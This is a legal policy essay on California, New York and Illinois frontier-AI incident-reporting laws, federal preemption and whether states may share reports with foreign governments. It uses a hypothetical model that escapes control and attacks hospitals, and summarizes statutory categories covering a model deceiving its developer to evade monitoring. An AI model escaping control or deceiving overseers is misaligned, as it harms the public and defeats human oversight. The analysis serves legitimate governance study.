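# US State AI Reporting Laws, Federal Preemption and the Federal Monopoly on Foreign Affairs

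## Why states hold the reports and Washington conducts diplomacy

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, to report serious safety incidents to the state. The US Constitution leaves diplomacy to the federal government, so information that another country may urgently need can end up with state officials who have no embassies and an uncertain right to deal with foreign governments. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have been looking for ways to override the state laws (preemption).

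Suppose a San Francisco developer loses control of a model, which breaks into hospital computers and harms patients in Oakland. The model has also started attacking hospitals in Montreal and Lyon that run the same software. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives the company 15 days from discovery to report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in Sacramento. If people face imminent death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force. According to the copy of the statute on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The form doesn't have to list the countries affected, though the description could mention them.

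The company may tell the Canadian and French governments itself, since nothing in the reporting section of SB 53 forbids it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has its own incident reporting, so the company may also have to tell the EU. But a company whose model has just injured people has good reason to choose its words carefully, and a foreign ministry will probably want to hear from a government. Cal OES has the official account, but the SB 53 clause listing the bodies to which California may pass a report names only the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The State Department, which could tell foreign governments through its embassies, may never have seen the report.

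### How the states came to hold the reports

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. California tried first, with a bill called SB 1047 that would have put duties on developers, on the companies that rent out computing power and even on auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office (Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53), Newsom then convened a group of academics to work out what a workable law would look like. Their report of June 2025 leaned heavily on transparency, and the next round of state laws did the same:

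- California: Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, the kinds of event that the law defines as reportable.
- New York: Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and from January 1, 2027, in the form the legislature gave it in March 2026, it will require incident reports within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS).
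- Illinois: Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it too takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar reporting duties and, for the first time in any state, compulsory outside audits.

The sponsors were open about filling in for Congress. In its press release on the signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office blames "the failure of the federal government" to enact a comprehensive AI policy and offers SB 53 as a model for the nation. Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), the bill did not reach Governor Hochul until December, and she insisted on amendments that narrowed it considerably. She signed it a week after President Trump issued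 an executive order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

Three of the fifty states cover close to all of this industry. The California Governor's Office counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state, and Dougherty (2026), covering the Illinois signing for Capitol News Illinois, reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. A law firm's client alert, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the result "essentially a national framework." That seems fair about who must report, but less so about where the reports go, since each state collects its own.

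This division of labor is odd, because the case for federal rules is stronger for frontier models than for any other part of AI. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews how Congress handled earlier technologies and concludes that central rules work well where there is one national market with large economies of scale, or where regulation needs expertise that the federal government is best placed to build. Model development meets both conditions. States legislate anyway when Congress is stuck, sometimes hoping to push it to act. For example, California issued the country's first limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s, and manufacturers called for a national standard only once New York and Pennsylvania were considering limits of their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules and allowed only California to apply for a waiver.

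Congress has not yet passed a law preempting state AI laws. In the summer of 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. A bipartisan House draft followed in June 2026, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described as one of a growing number of frameworks. By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, but said progress might be slow. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

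The executive branch has its own sources of information about AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. In June 2026 the White House also set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. According to CSIS, both arrangements concern a model's capabilities before release. Neither imposes a general duty on developers to tell the federal government when something goes wrong after release.

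### State power, federal supremacy and preemption

A state legislature may pass laws on almost any subject unless the Constitution or federal law prevents it. The Supreme Court calls this general power to govern the police power, and it covers public health, safety and welfare. Congress, by contrast, has only the powers that the Constitution lists. A duty to report dangerous incidents is an ordinary use of the police power, so California could create one without federal authorization.

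Where a valid federal law and a state law collide, the federal law wins. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to them. Preemption is the working out of that clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the research staff of Congress, divides it into express preemption and two implied kinds, which gives three forms:

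- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that the states may not legislate on some matter, as it did in 1978 for airline rates, routes and services.
- Field preemption: federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left the states no room. Pennsylvania lost its own registration scheme for foreigners in 1941 because Congress had enacted a complete federal one.
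- Conflict preemption: nobody can obey both laws, or the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to do. The Supreme Court's stock example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%.

Most preemption arguments are hard to make against an incident-reporting law. A company can send one report to Sacramento and another to Washington, so it is difficult to imagine a case where complying with both state and federal law would be impossible. Field preemption normally requires a federal regulatory scheme, and frontier AI has none. Even an extensive scheme may not be enough. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in 1990 the Supreme Court let a nuclear laboratory worker sue under state law over retaliation for reporting safety concerns, because the effect on the laboratory's safety decisions was not "direct and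 substantial." A state would argue that a developer required to disclose an incident could likewise go on making its own decisions about safety.

The other half of conflict preemption covers state laws that are an obstacle to federal purposes. It is the loosest of the tests. In 2000 the Court used it to strike down a Massachusetts law against doing business with Burma, partly because the law weakened the President's position in diplomacy. But the Court has also warned against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into whether state law is in tension with federal aims, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would abandon obstacle preemption altogether, though theirs is still a minority view. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose." They apply this presumption unevenly, and the Court has declined to apply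 it where the federal government has long had a significant presence, as in maritime commerce. Much may therefore depend on whether a judge sees a report about a runaway model as a matter of public safety or of foreign relations.

The bills in Congress attempt express preemption, which has none of this uncertainty. But Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field without also creating a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved.

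### What the Constitution provides on foreign affairs

No clause of the Constitution hands "foreign affairs" to anyone in so many words. The federal role comes from a number of separate grants, and a group of prohibitions on the states accompanies them. The main ones, from the National Archives' *The Constitution of the United States*, are these:

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article I, section 8 | Congress regulates commerce with foreign nations, declares war, and defines and punishes offenses against the law of nations |
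| Article II, section 2 | The President makes treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree, and appoints ambassadors and consuls with the Senate's consent |
| Article II, section 3 | The President receives foreign ambassadors |
| Article III, section 2 | Federal judicial power extends to cases affecting ambassadors and to disputes between a state and a foreign state |
| Article I, section 10, clause 1 | No state may enter into a treaty, alliance or confederation |
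| Article I, section 10, clause 2 | No state may tax imports or exports without the consent of Congress, except as far as its inspection laws strictly require |
| Article I, section 10, clause 3 (the Compact Clause) | Without the consent of Congress, no state may make an agreement or compact with another state or a foreign power, keep troops or warships in peacetime, or go to war unless invaded or in imminent danger |

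The ban on state treaties was a deliberate change. The Heritage Foundation's *State Treaties* explains that under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, a state could make a treaty with a foreign government if Congress consented. The framers of the new Constitution wanted much if not all of this power in the national government, so they banned state treaties even with consent but let Congress approve lesser agreements. They did not explain how to tell a treaty from an agreement. James Madison thought the distinction too obvious to need explaining, but according to the Supreme Court, its meaning was lost within a generation.

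The prohibitions in section 10 concern commitments, taxes and armed force. None of them forbids a state official to write to or call a foreign ministry. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States' Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022) describes states that keep offices overseas, send delegations and regularly sign pacts with foreign governments, mostly without asking Congress. California, for example, has a carbon-trading agreement with Quebec. States do this even though the Supreme Court has described the foreign affairs power as belonging to the national government alone and declared that in foreign relations "state lines disappear." If that were the whole law, California could not even warn the Canadian government of a danger.

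### Three separate questions

In the hospital case it is easy to run together three things that have different answers.

1. May the state pass its report abroad? This depends on the Constitution and also on the state's own statute. A state could be constitutionally free to warn a foreign government and still lack authority under its own law to hand over a confidential report.

2. Will Washington pass it on? The federal government's power to talk to Canada or France is not in doubt. Whether the report gets that far is another matter. SB 53 provides that California "may" transmit reports to the federal government, which leaves the choice with state officials, and federal officials would then have to decide whether to tell anyone else. Either could stop the report for good reasons or for none.

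3. Can federal action remove the duty to report to the state? If Congress preempts SB 53 and the RAISE Act without putting a federal duty in their place, future incidents may produce no compulsory report for anyone to forward, whatever the answers to the other two questions. A statute, an executive order and a lawsuit differ greatly in what they can do here. California has also left a door open itself: Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that opts to follow that rule may then have nothing to send to Sacramento.

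## What developers report to the states and who may see it

SB 53's reporting duty applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model have no duty to report.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, requires all frontier developers to report, but only large ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, risk a civil penalty if they don't. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General may sue over a missing report.

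### Which incidents count

Four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents:

- Interference with weights: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
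- Loss of control: a model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Deception is the only one of these that a company must report before any harm has happened. An earlier version of the bill was broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two weeks before the Governor signed the bill, explains that lawmakers responded to opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm."

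SB 53 leaves out some incidents that would interest foreign governments. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and no injuries followed, the company's home government and its allies would badly want to know, but the company would not have to tell California. On the natural reading of the $1 billion threshold, it also would not have to report a model that did $300 million of damage to European banks without injuring anyone. SB 53 therefore covers an event such as the 2026 OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only if it caused injuries or very large losses, or if the developer was deceived. In November 2026 state officials recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

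Harm counts wherever it occurs, so Cal OES could hold the official account of a fatal accident in Lyon that affected no Californian. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and no part of the act applies where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A secrecy clause in a defense contract might therefore block a report that California would otherwise receive.

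### Deadlines and the state portal

A company that learns more after sending Cal OES its 15-day report may amend the report but doesn't have to, so the "short and plain statement" on the original form could be all the state ever gets in writing.

When danger is imminent, the company must tell an authority within 24 hours, but that authority need not be Cal OES. The statute mentions law enforcement and public safety agencies "with jurisdiction," and its wording doesn't limit these to American agencies. If patients in Montreal were in immediate danger, the Montreal police would have jurisdiction, and the company could reasonably conclude that SB 53 required it to call them.

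The legislature may well not have intended this duty to cover reports to foreign authorities. The Assembly committee described it simply as a report to law enforcement. The statute also includes the words "as required by law", which could mean that another law must require the disclosure. Still, this is the only reporting duty in SB 53 under which a developer could report an incident directly to a foreign authority, without any decision by state officials.

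Developers file with the state through an online portal that belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that deals with cyber threats. On the portal's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the center invites developers to submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence. Members of the public, including people outside California, can also report incidents, so the hospital in Lyon could file its own report. Cal OES must review what developers submit but doesn't have to review reports from the public.

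An earlier draft had the Attorney General collect the reports, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It's unclear how well an emergency office will do this. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the 2025 expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies in charge and their resources. Companies also have little practice at reporting, since only three of the 13 that Bommasani's group studied regularly reported incidents.

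*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, makes a more basic objection, that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press coverage, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If a company keeps quiet about an incident, neither California nor the federal government has anything to pass on.

### Internal-use summaries

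Incident reports cover things that have gone wrong. A foreign government may care at least as much about a sudden jump in what AI can do, and the internal-use summary is more useful for detecting one.

Much of this information is already public for released models. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, though it may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. Any foreign ministry can read these summaries on the company's website. But a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and SB 53 requires no public report until the model is released.

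Every three months, a large developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The risks it must manage include a model getting around the company's own oversight. If a new model were much better at designing pathogens or at evading its monitors, the state would probably first learn of it from the summary.

California might not learn of a company's discovery quickly or in much detail. The company can choose a different "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing, and a discovery made the day after one filing could wait until the next. The company sends only summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, so it needn't include a dramatic improvement in mathematics or chip design unless it sees a catastrophic risk there.

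According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill included risk assessments of internal models in its public disclosure requirements, but lawmakers replaced them with confidential summaries. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict any reports about internal use to personnel "with a specific need to know the information." Because the restriction covers "any reports," it probably also applies to incident reports that involve internal use.

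### Whom California may tell

SB 53 allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to send incident reports and whistleblower reports "to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies" (section 22757.13(e)(1), as published on CounselStack). The list doesn't include foreign governments, and it probably doesn't include other American states, because "state agencies" in a California statute most naturally means California's own.

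The transmission clause may bar Cal OES from sending a report to anyone the clause does not list. Under an old rule of interpretation, a legislature that lists some things is presumed to have meant to leave out the rest. The drafters also knew how to write an open-ended list. A few lines earlier, the 24-hour rule refers to an authority, "including" any law enforcement or public safety agency, but the transmission clause has no such word. And if Cal OES could already send reports to anyone, the clause would be nearly pointless, since the agency would hardly need permission to send them to the Governor.

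A legislative finding at the end of the act supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It justifies secrecy on the ground that releasing some of the information in the reports could endanger people or make it harder to respond to an incident. But the finding is about disclosure to the public, and a confidential message to another government doesn't carry the same danger.

However, the clause only grants permission, and no sentence forbids Cal OES to send a report elsewhere. When the legislature wanted a prohibition in this section, it wrote one, saying that Cal OES "shall not include" certain information in its annual report. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally in favor of its purposes, and it finds that reporting is essential so that "public authorities are promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety." The French health ministry is a public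 authority, and a model that attacks hospitals is a risk to public safety.

The restrictive reading seems stronger. State agencies generally have only the powers that the legislature gives them, so the lack of a prohibition gives Cal OES little support. A court would also be reluctant to add a foreign government to the act's list of four domestic recipients.

Even on the restrictive reading, the clause restricts only sending reports. If Cal OES learns that a model is exploiting a flaw in hospital software, it could warn Montreal of the flaw in its own words without sending the company's report. The Governor, however, may receive the report itself, and SB 53 has no rule on what a Governor may then do with it.

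Internal-use summaries come closest to reporting a capability jump, yet they have the smallest audience. The transmission clause omits them, and the omission appears deliberate, because the next subdivision, on public records, covers incident reports, whistleblower reports and internal-use assessments. Cal OES therefore has no express authority to send a summary even to the White House. One could argue that the "personnel" with a need to know might include a federal biosecurity official, but this stretches the word a long way.

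Whistleblowers could tell the federal government about a dangerous unreleased model without going through Cal OES. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They may report to the Attorney General or directly to a federal authority. The transmission clause allows the Attorney General to forward their reports to the federal government. This part of the law does not protect an employee who reports to a foreign embassy instead.

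Before sending anything, state officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. None of these risks bars them from sending a report, and public safety can equally be a reason to send one, especially during an attack. But a cautious official can easily cite one of these risks as a reason to wait.

How quickly Cal OES sorts urgent reports from routine ones will matter as much as these legal questions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's practice for years. The study also expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

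### Public records and the annual report

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, so a foreign consulate can't use the Act to obtain them. The exemption removes the state's duty to release these documents on request, but it doesn't by itself forbid officials to share them voluntarily, which is why the transmission clause is so important.

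Foreign governments will probably be able to read the annual reports. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The act doesn't require anyone to publish either annual report, but publication seems likely. The state's online register entry for the incident report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each edition, and Cal OES already lists its submissions to lawmakers on a web page, *Reports to the Legislature*.

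The annual report will come too late to serve as a warning, since a reader abroad may see it a year after the incident. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymized description may well identify the company if it is detailed enough to be useful. The report doesn't have to include internal-use summaries. Still, a foreign government that read of three loss-of-control incidents in the past year would at least know to ask Washington about them.

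### Following a federal standard instead

The option of following a federal reporting standard in place of California's, also in section 22757.13, would work like this:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's on incident reporting and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
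2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. From then on the developer complies with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates California law.
4. If the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

Cal OES may designate a standard but doesn't have to, and each developer decides whether to switch to it. Even guidance can qualify, so California could make a voluntary federal scheme binding on the developers that choose it.

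A federal standard that required developers to report to a federal agency instead would help foreign governments in one way, because the reports would go to a government with embassies and California officials would not have to decide whether to forward them. But the annual report from Cal OES would shrink, and foreign readers would depend on whatever the federal government chose to publish.

Developers would still have to send internal-use summaries to California, because the provision excuses them only from "this section" and the duty to send summaries is in the preceding section, 22757.12. Federal officials might then have all the incident reports while California had the summaries but no express power to share them.

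### New York's wider discretion

New York took most of its law from California. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same four kinds of incident, the same fields on the form and the same 24-hour rule. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State, and again the harm can occur anywhere. As in California, penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, though the maximum rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one.

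New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, and can't wait until an internal investigation is complete. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a word that SB 53 doesn't define. So from January 2027, DFS will often hear of an incident well before Cal OES does. The earlier notice may suit DFS. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

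New York's transmission clause is also wider than California's. The office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries "to other governmental entities at their discretion." It may consider factors such as the severity of the incident, ongoing risks, legal obligations and the need to coordinate with other agencies or entities. It must consider sending the documents to New York's Attorney General. The office "may consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, whereas California's officials must strongly consider them.

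The RAISE Act defines sixteen terms, but "governmental entity" isn't one of them. In ordinary English the term includes the French foreign ministry, and nothing in the Act's definitions excludes it. The considerations the legislature listed, above all ongoing risks and the need to coordinate, also suit a warning to another country quite well.

The broad reading, which lets DFS send reports to foreign governments, is probably right, and it gives DFS a claim to statutory authority that Cal OES lacks. The limits that the Constitution places on states would still apply. There is a respectable argument for a narrower reading, because state legislatures usually write for officials at home and the same paragraph of the statute exempts any report sent to another governmental entity from New York's public-records law. That exemption helps a New York agency, which has to answer requests under that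 law, but is useless to a foreign ministry. However, it would be just as useless to a federal agency, which answers to federal records law, and it would be strange to conclude that New York may not send a report to the federal government.

DFS could state its own view in advance. The act authorizes the new office to write rules as needed, and the examples of what they might cover include "sharing plans and protocols." A rule could set out when the office would contact a foreign regulator and what it would demand in return, such as a promise of confidentiality. DWT points out that Cal OES has no comparable general rulemaking power under SB 53.

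The two states treat internal-use summaries very differently. In New York, large developers send them to DFS every three months, or on another schedule that the office agrees to. Staff must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to people authorized to know the information, but the transmission clause expressly covers the summaries. New York could therefore tell the federal government about a dangerous unreleased model when California arguably could not.

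The confidentiality provision seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts incident reports from the public-records law, along with reports of internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. The mistake probably comes from copying California's law, which put that duty in the earlier of the two corresponding sections. Someone seeking a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it. A court would probably hold that it does, as the legislature must have meant, particularly since the act elsewhere requires a confidential way of submitting summaries. Until a court rules, a developer worried about disclosure may keep its summaries short.

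New York's first annual report is due on January 1, 2028, a year after California's. It goes to the governor and legislative leaders and must include anonymized incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Like Cal OES, DFS may designate a federal standard, but New York also requires a developer that follows the federal rules to send DFS a copy of each incident report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. New York would therefore keep receiving reports under such an arrangement even if California stopped receiving them.

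### Illinois

Illinois's sharing rules resemble California's, but its reporting deadline is closer to New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report the same four kinds of incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They report to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and its Attorney General. Either may pass the report to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the same security risks as in California.

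The arguments about California's list therefore also apply to this one. Internal-use summaries are again missing, as are whistleblower reports, although employees may report directly to a federal authority. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act. The first annual report is due by January 1, 2029. Foreign readers may learn more from the independent audits that begin in 2028. Each large developer must publish a redacted version of its auditor's report, which includes the auditor's assessment of the developer's internal controls. The report won't cover particular incidents, but it may help a foreign government judge how far to trust what the developer tells it.

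Illinois also accepts a federal standard only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own, a condition that neither California nor New York imposes. It may be some time before a standard qualifies. If one did, a developer that chose it would count as complying with the entire act, and Illinois might stop receiving the internal-use summaries as well as the incident reports.

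### The three laws applied

The invented events below take place in January 2027, when all three laws will be in force, and involve a large developer whose models operate in all three states. The last column covers only the document itself, since officials might be able to warn more people in their own words.

| Event | Law | Reportable? | Deadline | Who may receive the document from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
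| A model escapes its developer's control and attacks hospitals in Oakland, Montreal and Lyon. Patients die and the attack continues. | SB 53 | Yes | 24 hours to an appropriate authority; 15 days to Cal OES | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate California agencies |
| | RAISE Act | Yes | 24 hours to an appropriate authority; 72 hours to DFS | "Other governmental entities," arguably including foreign ones |
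| | SB 315 | Yes | 24 hours to an appropriate authority; 72 hours to the emergency agency and Attorney General | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate Illinois agencies |
| Hackers copy the weights of an unreleased model. No death or injury follows. | All three | No, because interference with weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury | None | Nobody, unless the developer reports voluntarily |
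| A developer's risk assessment finds that a model in internal use could help a novice make a biological weapon. No incident occurs. | SB 53 | Only in the internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | No outside recipient listed; staff with a specific need to know |
| | RAISE Act | Only in the internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with DFS | "Other governmental entities," arguably including foreign ones |
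| | SB 315 | Only in the internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the emergency agency | No outside recipient listed; staff with a specific need to know |

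## What a state may say to, or agree with, a foreign government

New York's statute probably lets DFS send an incident report to a foreign government, and California's leaves Cal OES free to at least describe a danger in its own words. But a state statute can't authorize what the Constitution forbids. The two most relevant limits are the ban on state treaties and the Compact Clause, which requires Congress's consent for lesser agreements.

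The Compact Clause may also restrict mere conversation, depending on how much the word "agreement" covers. In 1840 the Supreme Court came within one vote of deciding that the word covers almost everything.

### The murder suspect in Vermont

In 1839 George Holmes was in a Vermont jail, wanted for a murder in Lower Canada, a British province. The United States had no extradition treaty in force with Britain, but Governor Silas Jennison ordered the local sheriff to take Holmes to the border and hand him to William Brown, "the agent of Canada." Vermont's highest court upheld the order, and Holmes took his case, Holmes v. Jennison, to the U.S. Supreme Court.

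An earlier governor had been more cautious than Jennison, who did not consult Washington. In 1825 the acting governor of Canada asked Vermont to return two British soldiers accused of robbery, and Governor Van Ness forwarded the request to Secretary of State Henry Clay. Clay replied that the President had no authority to comply because the old arrangement with Britain had lapsed and the two governments were still negotiating a new one, and Vermont accepted his answer.

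Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for himself and three colleagues, thought Jennison's order unconstitutional. He accepted that Vermont had made no treaty, which he defined as a written document "executed with the formalities customary among nations." But the framers had also written "agreement" and "compact," and Taney assumed they used no word needlessly. In his view, an agreement could be verbal, informal or implied, as long as both parties had assented to it and were acting on it. The record contained no letter from Canada, so he inferred the agreement from the order itself, because Vermont could not deliver Holmes to Brown unless Brown was going to accept him.

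Taney also thought the framers feared that foreign powers might use their contacts with individual states to gain influence there, and that the Constitution was supposed to "cut off all communication" between them. Even without the Compact Clause, he would have held that only the federal government could decide whether to surrender a fugitive, because foreign ambassadors are sent to the United States rather than to Vermont, and because different states might give the same country different answers. Read literally, his opinion would prohibit even routine contact, such as a phone call from Cal OES to Montreal.

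The opinion helps the states by distinguishing ordinary police power, which requires no dealings with a foreign government, from acting on a foreign government's behalf. Vermont could have jailed Holmes or expelled him to protect its own people, but it could not seize him as a favor to Canada. A warning about a runaway model is hard to classify this way. Telling Montreal about the attack on its hospitals mainly helps people in Montreal, but if the same model is still attacking hospitals in Oakland, California has its own reasons to exchange information with everyone else fighting it.

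Taney's opinion never became law, because the eight justices who took part split four to four and the Court dismissed the case without an opinion of its own. Justice Smith Thompson thought the Court had no jurisdiction, and he read the facts differently from Taney. He saw no request from Canada in the record and no arrangement with Canada. As far as he could tell, the governor had acted on his own initiative, out of a sense of justice. An unprompted warning to another country looks much more like Thompson's version of the case than Taney's.

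In United States v. Rauscher (1886), the Supreme Court found "little doubt of the soundness" of Taney's view that handing over fugitives belongs to the federal government, as quoted in *Extradition By The States Of The Union To Foreign State*, a chapter of an old treatise reproduced by Chest of Books. But handing a prisoner to a foreign state is a drastic act, and the quoted passage doesn't endorse what Taney wrote about communication in general.

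### How the Court narrowed the need for consent

The Court's modern approach began with Virginia v. Tennessee (1893), a border dispute. The two states had settled their border in 1803, and decades later Virginia tried to undo the settlement, partly on the ground that Congress had never expressly consented to it. The Court held that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that tend to increase their political power in a way that may interfere with the "just supremacy of the United States." It also found that Congress had in effect approved the border by relying on it for so long.

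Justice Stephen Field, who wrote the opinion, gave examples of agreements that do not need Congress's consent. If cholera threatened several states, Field thought it would be absurd to make them wait for Congress, which might not be in session, before they joined forces to keep it out. He was writing about agreements between American states, but an AI model that spreads from one hospital network to another poses much the same problem.

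U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission (1978) tested the rule on something more ambitious. A group of states had set up a permanent commission to coordinate how they taxed companies operating in several states, and to audit those companies on request. Congress had never approved it. U.S. Steel and other companies argued that the whole arrangement was therefore void. The Court conceded that the Compact Clause, read literally, would require consent for every agreement between states, "irrespective of form, subject, duration, or interest to the United States." It declined to read the clause that way and asked three questions instead:

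- Does the agreement let a state use any power that it would not have without the agreement?
- Does the state hand over sovereign power to an outside body?
- Is each state free to leave whenever it likes?

The tax commission passed on all three counts. In Northeast Bancorp, a 1985 case about regional banking laws in New England, the Court added a preliminary check on whether an arrangement is a compact at all. The "classic indicia" of a compact are a joint regulatory body, promises that take effect only if the other side acts too, a regional limit, and a ban on changing or leaving the arrangement on one's own.

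### The carbon market that California shares with Quebec

The fullest recent application of these tests to a state's dealings with a foreign government is Judge William Shubb's March 2020 ruling in *United States v. California*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. California and Quebec each limit greenhouse gas emissions and require companies to hold a permit for every ton they emit. Since 2014 the two governments have accepted each other's permits and sold them at joint auctions, which had raised about $12 billion for California by the time of the case. A 2017 agreement, which Ontario also signed, set out how they would cooperate. The Trump administration sued in October 2019, arguing that California had made a treaty or, alternatively, a compact that Congress had not approved.

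Shubb quickly rejected the argument that the agreement was a treaty. Following the 1893 decision, he reserved the word "treaty" for agreements of a political character, such as military alliances, shared government, transfers of sovereignty and general commercial privileges. California and Quebec had made no such agreement. Each set its own emissions targets and remained free to change its own law. The government's lawyers relied on a remark in a 2007 Supreme Court opinion that Massachusetts "cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India." Shubb could not tell what the Court had meant by it and treated it as a stray comment.

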